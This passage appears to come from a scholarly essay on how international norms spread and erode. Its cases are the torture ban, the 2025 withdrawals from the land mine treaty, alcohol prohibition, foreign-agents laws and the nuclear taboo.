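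Schmidt and Sikkink looked for the international evidence that McKeown lacked. No state withdrew from the UN convention against torture or from the two regional anti-torture treaties. More than forty more countries joined the UN convention after 2000, bringing the total to 162 by 2017.

The newer members also showed signs of weaker commitment. Ten of them, about a quarter, refused to let the convention's monitoring committee investigate them, compared with only five of the more than 120 earlier members, or about 4 percent. American influence may explain this, but countries that waited until after 2000 to join were probably more reluctant from the start. Other governments had also become stricter, and twenty-six of them formally objected to reservations that they thought undermined the treaty.

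Schmidt and Sikkink concluded that the effect varied with the kind of state. Democracies with strong legal enforcement tended to criticize the United States and reaffirm the norm. Some governments that already tortured called the Americans hypocrites and carried on as before. Countries that had helped with the secret programme appear to have committed more abuses afterwards, especially if their own legal protections were weak. This last finding is only suggestive, because the CIA may have chosen partners whose governments were already becoming more abusive.

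The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of McKeown's claim. A powerful state can weaken a norm at home and among its close partners without leading states in general to back away from it. It can also reverse course. The Justice Department withdrew the legal memos in 2004, although the abuse continued in secret prisons until late 2007. In January 2009, President Barack Obama ordered interrogators to keep to the methods in the army's manual.

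Whether such a dispute harms a norm may depend on what it is about. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguished disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, using the responsibility to protect and the whaling ban as illustrations. An argument over application can leave a norm stronger, because both sides take for granted that it binds them. The Bush administration seemed to be arguing only about how to treat terrorists. But the ban on torture allows no exceptions, so Schmidt and Sikkink regard any claim to an exception as a concealed attack on the norm itself. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, is more hopeful about such episodes, arguing that international institutions' responses to violations can develop the prohibition.

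### Land mines, from the signing to the withdrawals

The ban on antipersonnel land mines spread faster than almost any other norm in arms control. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa a little over a year later to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban, and Finnemore and Sikkink took this to be the tipping point. They wrote that 124 states then "ratified" the treaty in December 1997.

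Countries signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997, but most had not yet ratified it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December, and that Canada also ratified on the first day. MAG, a mine clearance charity, gives the same month for the treaty's opening for signature. The treaty was to take effect on the first day of the sixth month after the month of the fortieth ratification, so if 124 countries had ratified it in December 1997, it would have come into force in June 1998. It came into force in March 1999 because the fortieth ratification arrived only in September 1998.

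A signature generally expresses an intention to join a treaty, while ratification makes it binding. Support for the ban doubled in about seven months, a remarkable rise, but it took another nine months for forty governments to ratify. If the tipping point requires ratification by a third of all states, it came after the supposed cascade.

No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for 25 years, but in March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it intended to withdraw.

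| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited the growing threat from Russia, according to the Agence France-Presse report *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, published by Boursorama. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The four defence ministers said their countries needed more freedom to choose weapons to defend NATO's eastern border, and promised to keep obeying the laws of war and protecting civilians.

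Countries that withdrew are planning to acquire new mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. In 2025, the United States, which never joined the treaty, reversed its earlier limits on using mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

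Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal takes six months and a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not permit suspension and that Ukraine has since produced and used mines in violation of it. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it has a stake in the argument, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts also reject the suspension.

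Measured by membership, the damage looks small. The five countries that left are about 3 percent of all those that had ever joined. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over the same period, so the treaty lost a net two members and still binds 162.

The average does not show how concentrated the departures were. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, five left and Norway stayed. None of the treaty's other members, more than 150 countries, withdrew. Most of them had no comparable reason to want mines in 2025, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they faced an invasion.

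Norway's decision and Lebanon's decision to join during a conflict are evidence that the norm can have some influence even on states under threat, but they don't show how large that influence is. Finland and Poland had been among the last European countries to join, so they may never have been as committed as the others. But the Baltic states had joined earlier, and they left first.

Casualty figures are a poor measure of the withdrawals' effects so far. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But The National attributes the increase mainly to newly laid mines in Myanmar and to refugees returning to Syria, and neither country was a party to the treaty.

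Scholars detect norms by looking for excuses and reproaches, and by that measure the norm against mines still exists. The governments that left the treaty explained themselves, gave the required notice and promised to protect civilians. But the stigma was not strong enough to keep them in, and each respectable democracy that starts making mines again makes it harder to present the weapon as something only outlaws use.

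### Can a norm die?

Scholars have described several of these changes as the death of a norm. *How Norms Die* applies the phrase to American policy on torture and assassination. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare had died or were dying. Tanisha Fazal reached a similar conclusion about the rule that governments should formally declare war.

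Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, counted a norm as dead when governments had abolished it and as reinterpreted when they had narrowed its scope. They used six illustrative cases to develop an account of when each happens. In their account, both outcomes require challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders. Given such challengers, a precise norm in a changing environment will die, because governments cannot stretch its wording to fit the new situation, while a vague norm in a stable environment will survive in a narrower form.

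The land mine ban partly fits this account. It forbids antipersonnel mines in all circumstances, so a government that wanted them had no exception to use and had to leave. The whaling treaty allows permits for research, so Japan could keep hunting as a member for more than thirty years. Precise wording therefore makes violations easier to condemn, but it also gives a government that changes its mind a reason to leave.

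The weak part of the account is how to measure the strength of the two sides. The five states leaving the land mine ban are clearly weaker than the 162 remaining if strength means the number of states, which would explain why the ban still exists. The comparison is less clear if strength means military power, because the non-members include the United States, Russia, China and India. Unless researchers choose a measure before they know the outcome, they can always call the winning side the stronger one.

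In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined the norms on mercenaries, submarines, torture and declarations of war, and concluded that none had died. Each had become obsolete, been replaced or been modified. They count a norm as dead only if it has ceased "to exist in any form", which happens when the whole area of life it governed disappears, along with the related norms.

They blame the mistaken diagnoses on two habits of norm research. Scholars study one norm at a time, although each belongs to a larger structure of norms that can support it or take over its purpose. Scholars also treat compliance as the main sign of strength, even though norms can survive much disobedience and may recover decades later.

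The submarine rules show most clearly how far the two sides differ. Britain, Germany and the United States all broke them during the war. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol of 1936, but it declined to base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning. A scholar who measures compliance would say that the norm had died by 1942, while one who looks at the law would point out that a court still applied it four years later.

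This dispute is partly about the word "death," which Panke and Petersohn use for the end of a particular prohibition and Percy and Sandholtz use for the end of every trace of one. Unsurprisingly, norms rarely die under the stricter definition. But campaigners whose ban has become a much weaker rule will still be disappointed, even if the norm counts as modified rather than dead.

The more important disagreement is over what counts as evidence of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that researchers measure strength by a norm's legal status, by compliance, or by how far governments agree with it, and often reach competing conclusions. These measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for torture, when more states joined the treaty while its most powerful member broke the rule.

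Taking the longer view that Percy and Sandholtz recommend would help test whether norms recover, but the test needs a time limit. Without one, any norm that seems dead could still recover later, so no evidence could count against the claim that norms are resilient. A researcher following the land mine ban could decide now, for example, to count it as collapsed if members that Russia does not threaten withdraw without giving a reason and other governments stop objecting.

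## How do illiberal and harmful norms spread?

Most scholars welcomed the norms against torture, land mines and whaling, and have described setbacks to those norms as losses. Norms that most scholars dislike can also spread. If they spread the same way women's suffrage did, a norm's success is not evidence that it deserved to succeed.

### Who decides that a norm is bad

People call norms bad for at least three reasons. One is that they are illiberal. Liberals object to such norms because they restrict individual rights, political competition or outside scrutiny of governments. Supporters and opponents can often agree that a norm is illiberal but disagree about whether that is a fault. For example, a government that bars civic groups from taking foreign money may openly say that it values sovereignty more than freedom of association.

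Most people today think other norms did great harm. Slavery and imperialism are the usual examples, and Finnemore and Sikkink pointed out that many of the people who upheld them believed they were right to do so. The enslaved and the colonized often condemned these norms long before later generations did.

Well-meant norms can also have bad effects. What campaigners said and wrote is good evidence of their intentions, but someone still has to measure the harm and decide whether it outweighs the benefits.

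Supporters and opponents of a norm can agree on how many governments adopted it and still disagree about whether it was harmful, because that is a moral judgment. In 2010 the political scientist Mark Lawrence Schrad, in *The Political Power of Bad Ideas*, used the international wave of alcohol prohibition to explain how policy ideas of dubious merit succeed. He later wrote a global history of the temperance movement in which, according to a review by Persson (2022), he admitted that he had misunderstood the movement. Persson is on the board of a Swedish society for temperance history and plainly welcomed the change of mind, but Schrad makes the same argument himself in *Misconceptualizing Prohibition*, which asks historians to stop assuming that prohibitionists were enemies of liberty. In his later view, they wanted to stop governments and liquor businesses from profiting from other people's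 addiction.

Schrad changed his mind mainly about the campaigners' motives. His change of mind does not alter how far prohibition spread, and someone who accepts his new view can still think prohibition worked badly.

### The rise and collapse of alcohol prohibition

Campaigners against alcohol worked across borders long before any country banned it. Schrad told Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, that the American Robert Baird toured Europe in the 1830s and 1840s to promote temperance. The kings of France, Denmark, Prussia, Sweden and Russia all received him. By the late nineteenth century the movement also had the kind of organisations norm entrepreneurs need, such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Independent Order of Good Templars.

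Prohibition was only one of the alcohol policies Americans considered. Schrad (2007), in *Constitutional Blemishes*, classified 2,593 American magazine articles on alcohol policy from 1890 to 1950 and found that prohibition did not dominate the discussion until about 1906. The main alternative was the Swedish Gothenburg system, in which a trust of respected local citizens ran the liquor shops and paid the profits into a public fund, so no private seller gained by selling more.

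Prohibitionists had treated drinking as a moral failing, but the First World War gave them a better argument, and they began to present a ban as a patriotic sacrifice that would save food. Between 1915 and 1918, the number of American states with prohibition rose from 10 to 32. Only 4 to 13 percent of magazine articles on prohibition in these years criticized it, and the House of Representatives debated the constitutional amendment for less than six hours.

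By Schrad's count in 2007, ten countries adopted national prohibition.

| Country | Ban began | Ban ended | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1917 | 1932 | 15 |
| United States | 1919 | 1933 | 14 |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 1914 | 1925 | 11 |
| Newfoundland | 1915 | 1924 | 9 |
| Iceland | 1915 | 1922 | 7 |
| Norway | 1921 | 1927 | 6 |
| Turkey | 1920 | 1924 | 4 |
| Canada | 1918 | 1920 | 2 |
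| Estonia | 1918 | 1920 | 2 |
| Belgium | 1914 | 1915 | 1 |

Prohibition never came near the one-third threshold for a cascade, although ten adoptions in eight years look like the start of one. No more than eight of these bans were in force at once, and the world had about sixty states in 1930. Half of the bans lasted six years or less.

The result looks different if the norm is that governments should restrain the liquor trade. In a later article excerpted on the history website Bunk, Schrad wrote that scores of countries restricted the trade in the early twentieth century and that a dozen besides the United States banned it. Some of those weaker restrictions lasted. Most American states still use the licensing systems or state monopolies they set up after prohibition ended. A researcher could therefore record temperance as a failed norm or a fairly successful one, depending on how she worded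 the norm.

It is hard to tell how much governments copied one another. Seven of the ten bans began between 1914 and 1918, and governments at war may have adopted the same measure because they faced the same shortages. But there was some imitation. Schrad found that reports of wartime bans abroad encouraged American campaigners and made their own success seem more likely.

Narrow self-interest is a poor explanation for the first ban. Persson reports that alcohol taxes had supplied about 26 percent of tsarist Russia's revenue, and that Alexander II had violently suppressed a temperance movement to protect this income. His grandson's government gave up the income at the start of a war, though it may have valued sober soldiers more than the money.

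Governments also had good evidence that prohibition worked badly. Several had sent researchers to the United States, where states had been trying it since 1851. A semi-official Russian commission advised against prohibition in 1898. A Swedish investigator who visited in 1906 and 1907 reported that seventeen American states had tried it and only three still had it. The Committee of Fifty, a group of American researchers, had warned that people would evade the law and that it would corrupt officials.

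The campaign for prohibition won anyway, first in Russia and later in the United States. Its organisers were skilled, their argument was persuasive, and for a few years hardly anyone in the American press contradicted them. None of this made prohibition a sound policy, but someone who judged it in 1918 by how well its supporters had persuaded the country would have rated it highly.

Public opinion alone does not explain which countries adopted prohibition. Some polls suggested that an overwhelming majority of Swedes wanted it, yet Sweden never adopted it. Schrad attributes such differences to how each country makes policy. In the United States, for example, Congress overrode President Woodrow Wilson's veto of the law that put prohibition into effect.

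In the United States, the norm collapsed much as it had risen. Prohibition banned making, selling and transporting alcohol but not drinking it, so many people felt no guilt about breaking the law. The federal government and the states shared responsibility for enforcement, and each had reason to leave it to the other. After the crash of 1929, opponents argued that legal breweries would create jobs and pay taxes, and they pointed to countries that had already repealed their bans. In a national magazine poll in 1930, only 30.5 percent of respondents wanted to keep prohibition. The states ratified the amendment that ended it in 288 days, compared with 395 days for the amendment that introduced it.

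### Laws against foreign-funded groups

Many governments restrict civic groups that receive money from abroad. *Cutting civil society’s lifeline*, a report by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civic groups, describes a typical "foreign agents" law. The law applies to organisations that do anything the government considers political and that get a certain amount of foreign support, sometimes as little as 20 percent of their budget. These organisations must register, label their publications as foreign-funded and submit to audits, or risk fines and closure. The label stigmatises human rights groups by making them sound like spies.

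Legal restrictions on civic groups were multiplying well before Russia's 2012 foreign agents law, which campaigners usually call the model for them. The United States had passed a Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938. *Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020) tracked eleven kinds of restriction in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. The average number of restrictions at least quadrupled in countries that were not full democracies, and rose from 0.47 to 1.47 in the democracies. By 2016, about half of the 96 countries had special registration rules for foreign-funded groups.

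Counts of these laws vary widely because they measure different things. Rutzen (2015) reported that more than fifty countries "considered or enacted" restrictions on civil society between 2004 and 2010. Just Security counts more than 60 countries that adopted laws resembling foreign agents laws between 1994 and 2015. CIVICUS uses a narrower definition and names four countries that have passed Russian-style laws since 2020: Nicaragua, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador. Nicaragua's government has used its law, along with other measures, to close more than 5,600 organisations, roughly 80 percent of those that once operated there.

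Several governments have adopted or proposed new restrictions since the start of 2025. *Foreign agents laws* (Sih and Abruzzini) reports that Peru adopted a law in May 2025 that requires prior approval for all foreign-funded civic work and forbids groups to use foreign money for lawsuits against the state. El Salvador passed its foreign agents law the next month, and a restrictive law took effect in Paraguay in October. In April 2026, India's government introduced a bill to tighten its existing rules. Uganda's parliament received a "Protection of Sovereignty" bill the same month, which has since become law, according to Sih and Abruzzini. *Uganda to follow bad example with foreign agent law?* (Human Rights Defenders blog, 2026) describes the bill as making it a crime to promote a foreigner's interests against those of Uganda.

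Opponents of laws restricting foreign-funded NGOs have sometimes won. Ukraine's parliament repealed its law in January 2014, within weeks of passing it, after mass protests. Ethiopia repealed its law in 2019 after a change of leadership, and Hungary had to drop its law in 2020 after the European Court of Justice ruled against it. But Hungary's government set up a new office to investigate foreign influence three years later, and Georgia's government, which withdrew its bill after protests in 2023, passed a renamed version in 2024.

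These cases are exceptions. Glasius and colleagues examined three common restrictions on civic groups in detail and found that governments hardly ever revoked them. By contrast, all ten national bans on alcohol ended within twenty years. One likely reason is that prohibition affected millions of drinkers and cost governments revenue, while the restrictions mainly burden organisations that a government is happy to see weakened.

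### Copying, coercion and self-interest

Glasius and colleagues tested whether governments pass laws restricting civic groups because protests in nearby countries alarm them or because nearby governments have already passed such laws. Large protests in the region made no significant difference, but existing laws in the region did. The model predicted that a country would have about twice as many restrictions the following year if other countries in its region had one more on average.

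They also studied when countries adopted particular measures. They estimate that when the share of a region's countries with special registration rules for foreign-funded groups rises by ten percentage points, the remaining countries adopt such rules at a rate about 30 percent higher. The estimate is based on only 34 adoptions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 57 percent.

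These results have two weaknesses. Countries in the same region often share a type of government and a legal tradition, which could lead them to pass similar laws without influencing one another. The comparison of protests also controlled for anything that affected all countries in the same year. If the Arab uprisings of 2011 frightened governments everywhere, as Rutzen's account suggests, the comparison could have missed much of their effect.

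The wording of the laws is better evidence of copying. Glasius and colleagues read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa and found that 20 closely resembled foreign examples. A Bahraini law of 1989 barred associations from receiving money from foreigners and required permission to send money abroad, except to pay for books and leaflets. Oman adopted the same combination in 2000, and Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates followed. The shared exemption suggests copying because governments are less likely to come up with it independently than with a ban on foreign money.

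A government can copy a law without believing it is right. An official may borrow a neighbouring country's text because it saves drafting time, or because the neighbour suffered no serious consequences. Glasius and colleagues argue that each new law makes the next one seem more legitimate and less risky to a government's reputation. They choose not to separate belief from calculation, since both would lead a government to do the same thing. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict which country will act next, but it leaves open whether governments would keep the laws if their reputations began to suffer.

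These laws may also not express a norm at all. On Jurkovich's definition, a norm concerns what someone ought to do, and nobody reproaches a government for failing to pass a foreign agents law. Governments seem instead to be gaining permission, as they come to expect tolerance for restrictions that others once condemned. If so, the laws show the decline of a liberal norm, freedom of association, more than the rise of an illiberal one. However, their defenders appeal to the widely supported norm that foreigners should not secretly pay to influence a country's politics. Australia cited Chinese interference when it passed a registration law in 2018, although CIVICUS notes that this law covers only people acting for foreign governments and political organisations and has stronger safeguards.

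The evidence does not fit well with the idea that liberal norms spread by persuasion and illiberal ones by force. Glasius and colleagues thought coercion an unlikely explanation for the laws on civic groups. They did not test this themselves but relied on other research, which had found no sign that authoritarian powers make their help conditional on illiberal reforms. Conquerors and colonial powers imposed women's suffrage, a liberal norm, in many of the countries Teele studied.

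Self-interest also helps spread both kinds of norm. Politicians often gave women the vote because they expected women to support them, and governments restrict civic groups because they fear organised critics. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the harshest dictatorships, such as Turkmenistan, hardly need a foreign agents law because they never allowed independent groups to develop. The laws appeal most to governments that still face some opposition. Self-interest therefore helps explain which governments want such a law, while the example of neighbours helps explain when they pass it and what it contains.

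The laws restricting civic groups spread through officials who read other countries' laws, without a mass campaign. Travelling speakers, women's organisations and lodges campaigned for prohibition in many countries, much as movements did for suffrage and against slavery. The life cycle model describes prohibition's early stages well, but it fits the newer laws on civic groups only from the point where governments begin to follow one another.

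### Governments that promote rival norms

Authoritarian governments sometimes argue for their views abroad. Alexander Cooley (2015), in *Authoritarianism Goes Global*, argued that these governments had moved from resisting democratic norms at home to countering them internationally. They appealed to state security, respect for the diversity of civilizations and traditional values. They also used regional bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which China, Russia and several Central Asian governments cooperate on security.

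Cooley's best example is election monitoring. Most governments now accept that they should invite foreign observers. Some authoritarian governments also invite friendly observers, who approve elections that experienced monitors have criticized. These observers only have to produce a second opinion that the government can quote, not persuade anyone that fraud is acceptable, and many citizens will not know which observers to trust. A researcher who counted the countries that admit foreign monitors would record this as the spread of a democratic norm.

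Disliked governments do not always promote bad norms, however. In *Rogue States as Norm Entrepreneurs*, Wunderlich (2020) studied Iran, which American officials have called a rogue state. She chose it because most scholars saw such states as norm breakers and would not expect them to promote norms. She examined three causes that Iran has promoted: help for victims of chemical weapons, nuclear disarmament, and a right to enrich uranium.

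Iran behaved in many ways like an ordinary norm entrepreneur. It presented nuclear disarmament as a humanitarian duty, shamed the countries that have nuclear weapons and supported practical measures. Wunderlich compared it with Sweden, a much-admired campaigner for disarmament, and with North Korea, whose support for arms control she found largely self-centred lip service. Wunderlich's *Dedicated to the Good?* distinguishes reformists, who want to adapt existing norms, from revolutionaries, who want to overthrow the current order. She placed Iran between the two.

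Iran stood to gain from a right to enrich uranium, and shaming the nuclear powers also drew attention away from its own programme. But mixed motives are common among norm entrepreneurs, and many people who distrust Iran's government would agree with it that victims of gas attacks should be cared for. Wunderlich's study shows that a campaigner's reputation is a poor guide to a norm's merits. Because she studied only one such state in depth, her study cannot show how often similar governments act as Iran did.

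Campaigners for a new norm should therefore expect some opponents to act on principle. Groups that defend freedom of association face governments that invoke sovereignty, just as the gay rights campaigners in Bob's study faced religious conservatives. More information may persuade people who are indifferent, but it is less likely to persuade those who understand the proposal and think it wrong.

Such opponents may also be hard to see. Lake (2025), in *Can Progressives Learn from Constructivist Theories of International Relations?*, uses this to explain why a norm that seems to be winning can suddenly reverse. Moral criticism persuades some people and makes others feel insulted, and many of the second group conform in public while keeping their old beliefs. When a prominent person breaks the norm openly, these hidden opponents discover how many others agree with them, and support for the norm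 can collapse quickly. Lake's main example is the reaction against diversity programmes in the United States under Donald Trump.

His essay gives no data on how many Americans had been hiding their views, and some may have changed their minds. Anonymous surveys taken before and after such a reversal could help separate the two groups. A movement that relies on shame has particular reason to run them early, because shame gives people a motive to hide disagreement.

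## How much does the nuclear taboo prove about stigma?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Many scholars and officials credit a "nuclear taboo" for at least part of this restraint, and campaigners against dangerous AI cite it as a precedent. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the fullest case that the taboo is real in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). She argued that a moral stigma developed after 1945 and that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why governments have not used these weapons.

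### Restraint without fear of retaliation

The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence, since a government that fires a nuclear weapon can expect one in return. Tannenwald accepted that deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after about the late 1950s. Deterrence does not explain restraint toward enemies who had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them. Weaker governments also seem to have expected this restraint, since Argentina attacked Britain in 1982 and Iraq attacked American forces in 1991.

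Tannenwald defined the taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is prohibited. Like Finnemore and Sikkink, she kept the norm separate from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Her claim was more modest than many later versions of it. She thought the taboo was necessary to explain the overall pattern of restraint, but she did not claim that it explained most of it, and she allowed that luck played a part.

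She tested the argument on four wars in which the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She did not select only successes, since the United States used nuclear weapons against Japan. But that bombing came at the end of a world war, before any taboo existed, and much besides the taboo changed afterwards. Because this makes the comparison weak by itself, her argument depends mostly on what officials said while they were deciding. If the taboo mattered, we would expect some of them to have called nuclear use wrong or complained that other people thought so. Officials concerned only with material consequences would be expected to talk about targets, escalation and the supply of bombs.

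### What American officials said

In 1945 the few officials with doubts had to make the case against using the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of the time.

Attitudes had begun to change by the Korean War. In November 1950 a State Department officer warned that the atomic bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month President Harry Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering its use, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. The US government also received reports that officials in poorer countries thought Americans were willing to use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

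President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. In a secret meeting on 31 March 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles also said that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". This is the best evidence in Tannenwald's article, because both men saw the taboo as a nuisance and had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy in private.

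The records from that spring also show how little the taboo guaranteed. In May the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions, despite the stigma on chemical weapons. A few weeks later the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald concluded that the taboo had prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons and "bought time for other things to happen".

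Vietnam is her hardest test, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered "very little, if at all". A 1967 memo to his successor listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last, which the memo called "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons. When General William Westmoreland convened a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for the siege of Khe Sanh, Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak.

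Officials objected to the type of weapon as much as to the damage it would do. In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, described several hypothetical designs to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would produce only conventional effects on the target, and in another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Tannenwald noted that drawing the line at nuclear weapons can have the side effect of making very destructive conventional weapons seem more acceptable.

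President Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, but he cancelled it after large protests against the war. Tannenwald saw little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used nuclear weapons in secret. If she is right, stigma can restrain a leader who does not share it, as long as he expects others to condemn him. But the protesters opposed the whole war, and the plan also included a ground invasion and the bombing of dikes, so Nixon might have cancelled it even without a nuclear taboo.

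By 1991, top US officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons against Iraq. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided that he would not answer even a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. This fits a taboo that people have come to take for granted, but the United States also expected to win without nuclear weapons.

### Practical reasons for restraint

Officials had practical objections in each of these wars. In Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets, and feared that an indecisive nuclear attack would make the weapons less frightening elsewhere. The shortage of bombs cannot explain why Eisenhower did not use them, because the stockpile grew from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. In Vietnam, Johnson's advisers worried that China would enter the war and that the United States might then need nuclear weapons to defeat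 it.

Tannenwald replied that such reasons were not always independent of the taboo. In Korea, officers who favoured nuclear use tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it tended not to. Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon may also have delayed the training and planning that battlefield use required. She argued that the United States had adequate conventional forces in 1991 partly because stigma had long encouraged it to develop alternatives to nuclear weapons.

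This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a shortage of targets, a lack of training and a strong conventional army can all count as effects of the taboo, almost any record of restraint will support it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to find officials who changed their military assessment after moral attitudes changed, or who admitted that a nuclear strike would work and rejected it anyway. McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, is not a clear example, because he said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam was neither morally acceptable nor militarily desirable.

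Much of the explicit moral language also comes from memoirs and later interviews. Retired officials have reason to present their restraint as a matter of principle, and Tannenwald herself found it implausible that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision, as McNamara insisted. The minutes from 1953 are more reliable because the speakers were arguing against the taboo at the time. The minutes support the narrower claim that American leaders expected nuclear use to damage them politically. All four cases are American, so they cannot show why Soviet or Chinese leaders held back.

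### Would the public object?

If most Americans felt a strong taboo against nuclear weapons, they should reject them even when they would work better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* with a survey experiment, giving people randomly assigned versions of a story about a terrorist group with a nuclear weapons laboratory. Respondents compared a conventional strike with a nuclear one. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

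Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then built a scenario that resembled Truman's choice in 1945. According to Washington Monthly, they gave mock Associated Press articles to three nationally representative groups of American adults. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, describes a story in which Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking an aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States can then either sacrifice 20,000 soldiers in a ground attack or use a nuclear weapon on Iranian civilians.

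Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60 percent of respondents supported a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 percent supported one that would kill two million. The difference in support was not statistically significant, although the number of Iranian deaths per American soldier saved rose from 5 to 100. Stanford News (2017) reports that support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who approved of the death penalty. Another version of the survey also offered an equally effective diplomatic settlement, and Sagan presented those results as the good news.

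These results cast doubt on whether falling approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is evidence of a growing taboo, as it seemed to be. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved, and approval has fallen a great deal since. Sagan and Valentino pointed out that Japan is now an ally and wartime hatred has faded, so people may have changed their minds about Japan more than about nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* concluded that the public could not be relied on to restrain a president inclined to war.

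One objection is that survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticized scenarios "stripped of real political stakes and context", and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. The choice in the Iran scenario is also unusually stark. Respondents do not have to consider a visit from the British prime minister or crowds of protesters, as American leaders did in 1950 and 1969. Approving of an attack the president has already ordered is easier than choosing to order it.

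The way a survey asks the question can change people's answers. Carpenter, who studied neglected campaigns, and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the 2017 experiment and found in 2020 that support for bombing a city fell when the survey also prompted people to think about the laws of war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. It found no general human approach to nuclear weapons, because answers depended heavily on context, ways of thinking and personal differences. It warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using nuclear weapons.

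Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge a foreign government's nuclear attack more harshly than their own government's. American planners had assumed so in 1950, when they predicted that more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just. In Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India, support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when people's own country did. According to Schwartz's summary in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear attacks by allies or partners, although none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons.

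This finding matters because the narrower version of Tannenwald's argument depends on expected condemnation. It requires only that Dulles believed allies would react badly, not that he thought nuclear use was wrong. If allied citizens would tolerate nuclear use, the restraint rests partly on a mistaken belief, and a leader who noticed the mistake might feel freer to use the weapons. Allied governments may still react more strongly than their citizens, as Attlee's did, because they also have to worry about being drawn into the war.

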